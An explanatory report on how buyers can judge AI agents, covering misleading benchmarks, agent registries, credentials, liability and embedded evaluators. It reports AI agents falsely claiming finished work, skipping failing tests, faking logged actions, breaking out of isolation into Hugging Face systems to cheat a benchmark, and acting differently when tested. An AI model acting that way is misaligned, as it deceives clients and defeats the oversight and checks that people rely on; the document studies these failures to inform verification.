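None of these studies shows that an agent meant to deceive, though it is reasonable to assume this of an applicant who invents a degree. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats a false completion report as a mismatch between the report and the record, not as evidence of intentional deception. An agent that can't open a file and guesses its contents counts as faithful if it says so, and as unfaithful if its report implies that it read the file.

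An AI agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is contradicting a record in its own input. This differs from an ordinary factual mistake, such as giving the wrong date for a battle, where the agent may never have had the right date.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. The first is that graders in training see a convincing summary but can't always check the work behind it. An agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it, so training rewards hiding it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the false claims of o3, one of its earlier models. The second is that the training tasks were easy enough for models to do everything they reported. Training would then never have separated finishing a task from saying it was finished, and the difference would appear only on long or tedious real jobs.

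As a remedy, OpenAI included impossible tasks in training and rewarded models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave a misleading report in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

### How a benchmark score can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, much as applicants list exam results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on a puzzle test and 100% on a cybersecurity test. Such scores can mislead in several ways, even if they are accurate.

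Models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new problems, but 30 of a test's 100 questions were in its training text. If it gets all 30 right and solves 40% of the other 70, it scores 58%. The ARC Prize, a contest built on reasoning puzzles, therefore reports top scores only on hidden questions, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). To test a commercial model, however, the organisers have to send questions to the developer's computers, and they call this set "semi-private".

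AI models give different answers on different attempts, so reporting only the best of many runs can overstate how well a model performs. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score will usually fall between 40 and 60. Someone who runs the test 20 times and publishes the best result will typically report about 59. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an earlier case study in which agents trained many nearly identical systems, submitted the best result on each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. When the researchers removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

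A model may find a way to score points without doing the task. One Reddit user in the study by Mittal and colleagues asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. In a more serious case in 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 records of agent activity.

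Many benchmarks now use an AI model to mark open-ended work, and a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mark 30 of the research papers. It passed 12 of them for integrity, while the official judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Both judges gave the best marks to OpenAI's agents, so favouritism towards the judge's own developer doesn't seem to explain their lead.

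### One puzzle test, two scores

The test setup can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize's newest test, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of moves a model makes with the number human players typically needed. The software around the model, called a harness, determines what the model can remember from one move to the next.

ARC Prize tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, the model also keeps its private reasoning between moves, and the developer's own system condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's results in both setups. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz,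 quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra's successor. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the figures for the oldest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cover only the games that anyone can play online.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

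OpenAI argues that the standard setup understates what its models can do. The setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and as the record grew it could no longer see the oldest moves. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long histories, so customers would get something close to the adapted setup. ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the only like-for-like comparison between developers, and now publishes both scores.

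A client choosing between two developers' models needs scores from the same setup, while a client who has already chosen OpenAI's product learns more from the adapted score. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The adapted setup contains no hints about the games, so the model still has to solve them, and both setups use the same model.

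Comparing a score from one column with a score from the other can mislead. In another 2026 post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% in the standard setup, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. A reader who saw only "100%" and "79%" would put the two models in the wrong order. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that the 100% needed a special setup. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, without mentioning the setup in that sentence.

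Even a perfect score in the right column would leave open how well a model does real work. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and goals, which players have to work out, whereas real work is more complex and open-ended. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports complaints from early testers that GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper counterpart got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI believes that some of these testers missed last-minute improvements.

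### Freelance projects as a work sample

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes much closer to a hiring decision. It gives agents real freelance projects that clients have paid people to do, and human evaluators compare each result with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good. Claiming success doesn't raise an agent's score, because the evaluators look at the work.

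In October 2025 the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of freelance projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same announcement puts GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, although that model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a cybersecurity test.

The index is the best available evidence on whether agents can do freelance work, but it averages many kinds of project, so a client can't tell from it whether a particular project will go better or worse than average. The agent's own report could help if it were reliable. Suppose an agent does 100 projects for a client and 41 of the results are good enough. The agent reports success on all 41 and on 80% of the 59 failures, which is about the rate at which agents misreported incomplete reviews in the file-review study. The client receives 88 reports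 of success, and only 47% of them are true.

If the agent instead admitted 80% of its failures, the client would receive 53 reports of success, and 77% of them would be true. The agent would have to succeed on about 73 projects in 100, instead of 41, to make its reports that reliable without becoming more honest. The 80% comes from a different kind of task, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that honest reporting could help a client as much as a far more capable model would.

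### Résumés, portfolios and exams

Most of these problems have a counterpart among human applicants, though the match is never exact.

| Human applicant | AI agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Embellished résumé | A final report that overclaims | The agent's actions usually leave a record that a client can check |
| Portfolio of selected work | The best of many runs, or a developer's choice of benchmarks | The developer makes the selection, and extra attempts cost little |
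| Exam questions bought in advance | Test questions in the training text | The developer may not know that they were there |
| Exam taken at home on the candidate's own computer | A test in the developer's preferred setup | The client may end up using the same setup |
| Exam in a test centre | Hidden questions and one setup for every model | The result applies to one version, which the developer may soon replace |
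| Supervised work sample | Remote Labor Index | Evaluators can give the same project to many agents, or to one agent many times |

The most useful difference between an AI agent and a job applicant is that the agent's work can be recorded. A client can log every file an agent opens and every command it runs, but an employer can't replay the database migration that an applicant says she led. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in an agent's report with such a log. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for such claims in the same log, it found 60%.

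Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program for research papers that certifies a number only if the words around it match the label on the result in the agent's files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly sourced. But most of the numbers it did not certify were also correct, so a client who treated them all as false would make the same mistake as an employer who rejects every applicant whose degree search finds no record.

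A log is good evidence only if the agent can't alter it, as the faked actions in the Hugging Face case show. The client or the platform should therefore record the log outside the agent's control. Most clients won't read it themselves, and a program that reads it for them will miss some false claims.

Agents also lack the incentives that keep many people honest. An applicant who lies risks dismissal, expulsion or a damaged reputation. An agent has no career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on its developer or on the business that sells its services. Spence's condition for a useful signal also fails here. Writing "I reviewed every file" takes an agent no more effort when it is false than when it is true, and skipping the files takes far less effort than reading them, so a client learns almost nothing from the statement alone.

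A benchmark score applies to one version of a model in one setup. A person who passes an exam will probably be much the same a year later, but a developer can replace an agent's model overnight and keep the product's name. A client who chose the agent for its score would then need the new version tested, preferably by someone other than the developer.

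## Identity, ratings and outside audits for AI agents

An agent's model can change while its name stays the same. The company that runs the agent can also rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools overnight, and the agent keeps its old ratings. A client who hires a freelancer with five years of good reviews, by contrast, usually gets the person who earned them.

### What counts as the same agent

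A benchmark measures a model in a test setup, but a client hires the model together with everything around it. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a claim of reliability should apply to one "deployment", identified by the model and its version, the harness and its settings, the tools, the access rights, the place where it runs, the accountable owner, and the time when this combination was in use. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts, so a good record in the first is weak evidence of how it will perform in the second.

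Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add in *AI Identity* that agents are easy to copy. Anyone who has a model's files can run many copies at once, and only special hardware can tie an identity to one of them. One copy's record is still good evidence about another with the same model, instructions and tools, because the two should fail equally often on the same work. This isn't true of two people. One copy's record stops applying to the other when they diverge, for example because one has stored notes from earlier jobs.

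Copies of an agent make it harder to find out which one did what. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations give each agent its own identity, while 45.6% run agents on shared keys, which are passwords for software. If five agents use one key, the accounting system's log shows only that one of the five approved a payment, so nobody could use it to compile a reliable record for any of them.

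### A public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly so that no single company can rewrite it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025 to let agents from different organisations hire one another without already trusting each other. The standard went live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, in January 2026. By 1 September it had 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains, according to the latest version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

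The standard defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. A company offering a bookkeeping agent would use them like this:

1. **Register.** The company adds the agent to the Identity Registry, which issues a numbered token to the company's account. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where clients can reach it.
2. **Work.** A client finds the agent, sends it a job and pays. The job and the payment take place outside the registries.
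3. **Rate.** The client posts a number to the Reputation Registry, with labels such as "quality" or "uptime" if it wishes. It can link to a file containing proof of payment.
4. **Validate.** The company can ask an outside validator to check a job. The validator posts a score from 0 to 100 in the Validation Registry.
5. **Choose.** The next client decides which reviewers and labels to count. The registry can calculate an average, but it leaves more elaborate scoring to other services.

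A validator could deposit money that it forfeits if it cheats, then run the job again. It could also check a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the result, or rely on a secure chip that signs a statement about the software running on it. The proof and the chip can show that the seller used the advertised model, but not that the model did the bookkeeping correctly. Running the job again gives better evidence that the work is correct, though the same model can produce different results from the same input, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that either result is wrong.

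The token is a weak form of identity. Its owner can sell it, and the buyer gets the agent's number and ratings, much as someone can take over an established freelance account. The owner can also change the registration file. According to a later draft on Ethereum's standards site, the system cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

### What the ratings were worth

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and rating on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They looked for Sybil attacks by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account. If one account had funded several reviewers, directly or through other accounts, they treated those reviewers as a coordinated group.

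| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
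| Typical cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Ethereum's agents lost the least because flagged reviewers wrote fewer than half of the ratings there. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 accounts wrote nearly all of the ratings.

A shared source of money strongly suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because a platform that pays its users' first transaction fees could fund many unrelated accounts. A careful cheat could also avoid this test by funding each account through a separate route. Xiong and colleagues found other signs of automation in the largest groups, such as the same scores and labels repeated across long series of agents.

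The more basic weakness is that accounts can rate agents they never hired. Early drafts required an agent to authorise clients before they could leave feedback, but this let the agent keep out honest critics and didn't stop its owner from authorising fake clients. In the deployed version, any account can rate an agent except its registered owner or operator, who can get round the ban by opening another account. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type used by x402, a common system for paying agents.

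Even genuine ratings are hard to combine, and their average is meaningless, because the standard sets no scale. Some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100, and on Base more than 700 entries are amounts of revenue.

The average is also easy to manipulate. If an agent has 10 ratings that average 80, its owner can raise the average to 90 with one fake rating of 190, because (10 × 80 + 190) ÷ 11 = 90. The registry accepts a rating that high. A large negative rating would ruin a competitor's average in the same way. If the registry rejected anything above 100, the owner would need ten fake ratings of 100, because (10 × 80 + 10 × 100) ÷ 20 = 90. On Base, those ten ratings would cost less than three cents.

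The study doesn't show that anyone lost money by believing a fake rating. Most of the agents probably do little business, and half of the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received about 70 cents or less. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026), which covers only Ethereum, calls registrations there "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". Registrations and ratings are also concentrated on different blockchains. According to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), BNB Smart Chain has 61.6% of the registered identities but 2.2% of the ratings, while Base has 10.5% of the identities and 79.5% of the ratings. The registry data so far are therefore poor evidence of how the standard would perform in a busy market, where there would be more genuine ratings but also more reason to fake them.

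The Validation Registry, the part of the standard that would check the work itself, is also untested. Xiong and colleagues found none in live use on any of the three blockchains.

### Making a fake rating expensive

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the median, the middle rating, so that one extreme rating can't distort the score. In the example above, the owner would need 11 fake ratings to outnumber the 10 genuine ones. Those would still cost only about three cents in total, so the median helps only if each rating costs enough to deter the owner.

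They also suggest requiring proof of payment. On a freelance platform, a fake client loses the platform's commission on every sham job, but an owner who pays their own agent directly over a blockchain recovers everything except a tiny fee. Proof of payment would keep out reviewers with no money, but it wouldn't deter an owner who can reuse the same $50 for each payment. Two of their other proposals would work better against that owner: limiting the influence of all accounts with the same funder, and requiring reviewers to deposit money that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating.

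*AgentValve* (2026) proposes basing trust on past dealings between agents. Each agent limits how far it trusts each partner. If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to members of a ring, the ring can create a thousand more members and still have only $20 of trust to use. This limits the damage, but it has the usual drawback that newcomers start with no one's trust.

### Signed capabilities and bounded claims

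A buyer could ignore anonymous ratings and rely on a statement signed by a body that has examined the agent. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the signed credentials already described for degrees, with the agent in place of the graduate. A controller creates the agent's keys and registers its identifier on a blockchain. The issuer signs a claim about what the agent can do, such as process invoices.

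A signed claim about an agent last month is weak evidence of its condition today if its software changes. Xu and colleagues therefore have the other party to a job send the agent a challenge, which it must answer at the time of the job with evidence of its current condition, such as its workload. On an Ethereum test network, the process took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees.

AgentDID's security depends on the controller and issuer behaving honestly. A dishonest issuer could certify agents it never tested, much as the Florida nursing schools did with students. An agent's owner could also move its key to another model. A valid answer to the challenge shows who holds the key, so a buyer would need evidence from the machine running the agent to know which model is behind it.

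A signed claim such as "can process invoices" is also too vague to test. Hsu and colleagues, one of whom used to run the federal agency that supervises America's national banks, want financial firms to make a narrower claim, which they call an Agent Reliability Profile. It has four parts:

- **Autonomy.** Five tiers run from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts without approval inside fixed limits. In the middle tier, the agent carries out several steps but a person approves every important action.
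- **Domain.** The profile names the setting in which the claim holds, such as one kind of loan application.
- **Actions.** It lists what the agent may and may not do.
- **Controls.** It lists what contains the agent, such as software that blocks payments above a limit.

Any part of the profile can turn out to be false. For example, the claim that a person approves every action fails if the logs show somebody clicking "approve" every two seconds. The firm cannot issue a profile for an agent with a serious safety failure, even if the agent does well on average. The profile also states how long it is valid and which changes cancel it, such as a new model, more tools or wider access.

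The proposal has three levels of evidence: the firm's description of its own agent, the firm's tests of the agent in its own systems, and the same tests run by an independent assessor. An outside buyer should give the first level about as much weight as a résumé. The second is more useful, but it still relies on the firm to assess its own agent.

Hsu and colleagues circulated the profile as a draft for comment in September 2026, so there is no record yet of how well it predicts failures. Large firms could also struggle to keep profiles up to date. The bank BNY says 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues propose one profile for the platform, with limits that no agent built on it can exceed. That profile covers only containment, not the quality of any agent's work.

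Official standards are at an earlier stage. Otsuka and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus but no instructions for implementing it. Its AI centre, CAISI, had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The review found that existing technology can establish which program is connecting to a system, but it found no standard that covers a chain of delegation, in which a client authorises one agent, which passes part of the job to a second, which hires a third. A buyer who checks only the first agent's credential may not know which agent did the work.

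### Somebody to hold liable

A buyer needs to know who will pay if the agent makes a costly mistake. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies to improve a slow internet connection. Together, the agents connect to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the police arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the plan.

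Arbel and colleagues first want to tie every action by an AI agent to a human. They call this "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. To achieve it, they propose the "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI agents. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and the law would not attribute an action without one to the company. The owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

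They also want the law to be able to influence the agents directly, which requires "thick" identity, meaning stable units with consistent goals. An A-corp would have money and computing power that its agents need. They argue that the managing agents would guard these resources and share control only with agents that have the same goals, while badly run A-corps would go broke. No real cases yet support this argument about how such companies would evolve. It also requires agents to respond to losses as a business does, which is doubtful for an agent that keeps no memory between jobs.

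Human ownership is useful to a buyer even without any of this. But an identifiable owner may be unable to pay, especially if it is a shell company like those in the North Korean cases. The A-corp would need minimum capital or insurance for its liability to be worth much. Otsuka and colleagues found that no country had yet established rules on liability for autonomous agents. For now, a buyer's best protection is probably an ordinary contract with a company that has something to lose.

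### What a clean record proves

With genuine ratings and a known owner, a buyer can start to draw conclusions from an agent's record. If an agent fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

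(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tasks, the buyer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. Thirty clean tasks support only a limit of 10%. A limit of 1 in 10,000, which a buyer might want for a mistake that could bankrupt the business, would require 30,000 clean tasks. A single failure in 300 tasks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

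The result holds only for the version that did the tasks and for tasks of the same kind. An agent that does 100 tasks a month and gets a new model every month never has more than 100 relevant tasks on record, so its record can never support a claim stronger than "under 3%". A buyer might reasonably give some weight to the old version's record if the change was small, but the formula can't be used to work out how much. Even a new version that is better on average may be worse at the buyer's task.

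The tasks also have to be independent, because 300 invoices from one supplier in one format may be closer to a single test repeated 300 times.

A track record also includes only the failures that clients notice. If they notice half, 300 apparently clean tasks show only that the failure rate is below about 2%. This is a serious problem for agents, which often report success on work they haven't finished.

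An owner can also hide an agent's failures by running copies of it under different names. Suppose an owner runs ten copies of an agent with a 1% failure rate, gives each one 300 tasks, and advertises only those with no failures. The chance that at least one has a clean record is about 40%. Fees on Base are a fraction of a cent, so abandoning the other names costs almost nothing. A buyer therefore needs the results of every copy the owner has run, or a fresh test on tasks the owner didn't choose.

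### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A buyer can't inspect the model underneath an agent and relies on the model's developer for information about how it behaves. Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because models may cause serious harm while a company is still using them internally. It adds that the risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

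Since October 2026, two leading developers have let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

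METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

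That right makes the report more trustworthy than one with silent cuts, and there are good reasons to keep some technical details secret. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of the redacted material could support more than one interpretation.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope, and their access varies. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or OpenAI's controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

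The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already said in September that assessors should give it time to fix problems before they publish. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's tests miss deception, because customers are relying on the model in the meantime. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work.

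OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise. He hopes it will lead to fuller access.

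A buyer of a bookkeeping agent would get only indirect help from either programme. The evaluators mainly look for dangerous behaviour in the models and weaknesses in the companies' safeguards, and they don't test whether an agent posts invoices to the right account. Transluce's work is the most relevant, since a developer whose tests miss deception may also miss false reports of finished work. An evaluator's approval of a model wouldn't cover the instructions, tools and access that another company adds to it.

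### A credential for an invoice agent

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to compare suppliers' invoices with its orders and approve payment when they match. Each statement in the agent's credential should come from someone who can check it and doesn't profit if it is false.

| Field | Entry | Who must vouch for it | Why the seller's word isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named company with $1 million of liability cover | The company register and the insurer | A shell company can't pay for mistakes |
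| Model | The exact version | The model's developer, or the cloud company that supplies it | The seller saves money by switching to a cheaper model |
| Instructions and tools | A hash of the files, which changes if anyone edits them | The company that hosts the agent | The seller can change them after the test |
| Permissions | May approve up to $500, but may not add a supplier | The wholesaler's own bank and accounting system, which enforce the limits | Instructions alone don't stop a payment |
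| Test record | 300 correct invoices and 300 faulty ones, with no mistakes | An independent tester who chose the invoices and lists every attempt | The seller can publish the best of many runs |
| Validity | Three months, or until the model, instructions or tools change | The tester, who keeps a public list of cancelled credentials | The seller has little reason to report a change |

The tester should use as many faulty invoices as correct ones because an agent that approves everything would have a perfect record on correct invoices. If only 15 of the 600 were faulty and the agent caught them all, the tester could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 18% of faulty invoices. If 300 were faulty and the agent caught them all, the tester could conclude that it misses under 1%.

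The wholesaler can then estimate its risk. If the agent fails on at most 1% of invoices, it makes no more than about 20 mistakes a month. With a $500 limit on each payment, those mistakes could cost at most about $10,000, and probably far less. An owner with $1 million of cover should be able to pay that, if the contract makes the owner liable.

Two weeks later, the seller switches the agent to a newer model. The hosting company or the developer reports the change, the tester cancels the credential, and the wholesaler's software detects the cancellation before the next payment. The wholesaler can have a person approve every payment until the agent passes a new test. This depends on the host and the developer agreeing to report changes, which could annoy a seller who is also their customer.

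Nobody appears to issue a complete credential like this yet, although most of the parts exist. The hardest part to arrange is probably the independent tester. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and the same ought to apply here. But if the seller doesn't pay for the test, the buyers have to. At $2 an invoice, testing an agent on 600 invoices costs $1,200 for every new version. That is a lot for one wholesaler, but a hundred wholesalers would pay $12 each. They could share the cost only if their invoices were similar enough for one test to cover them all.
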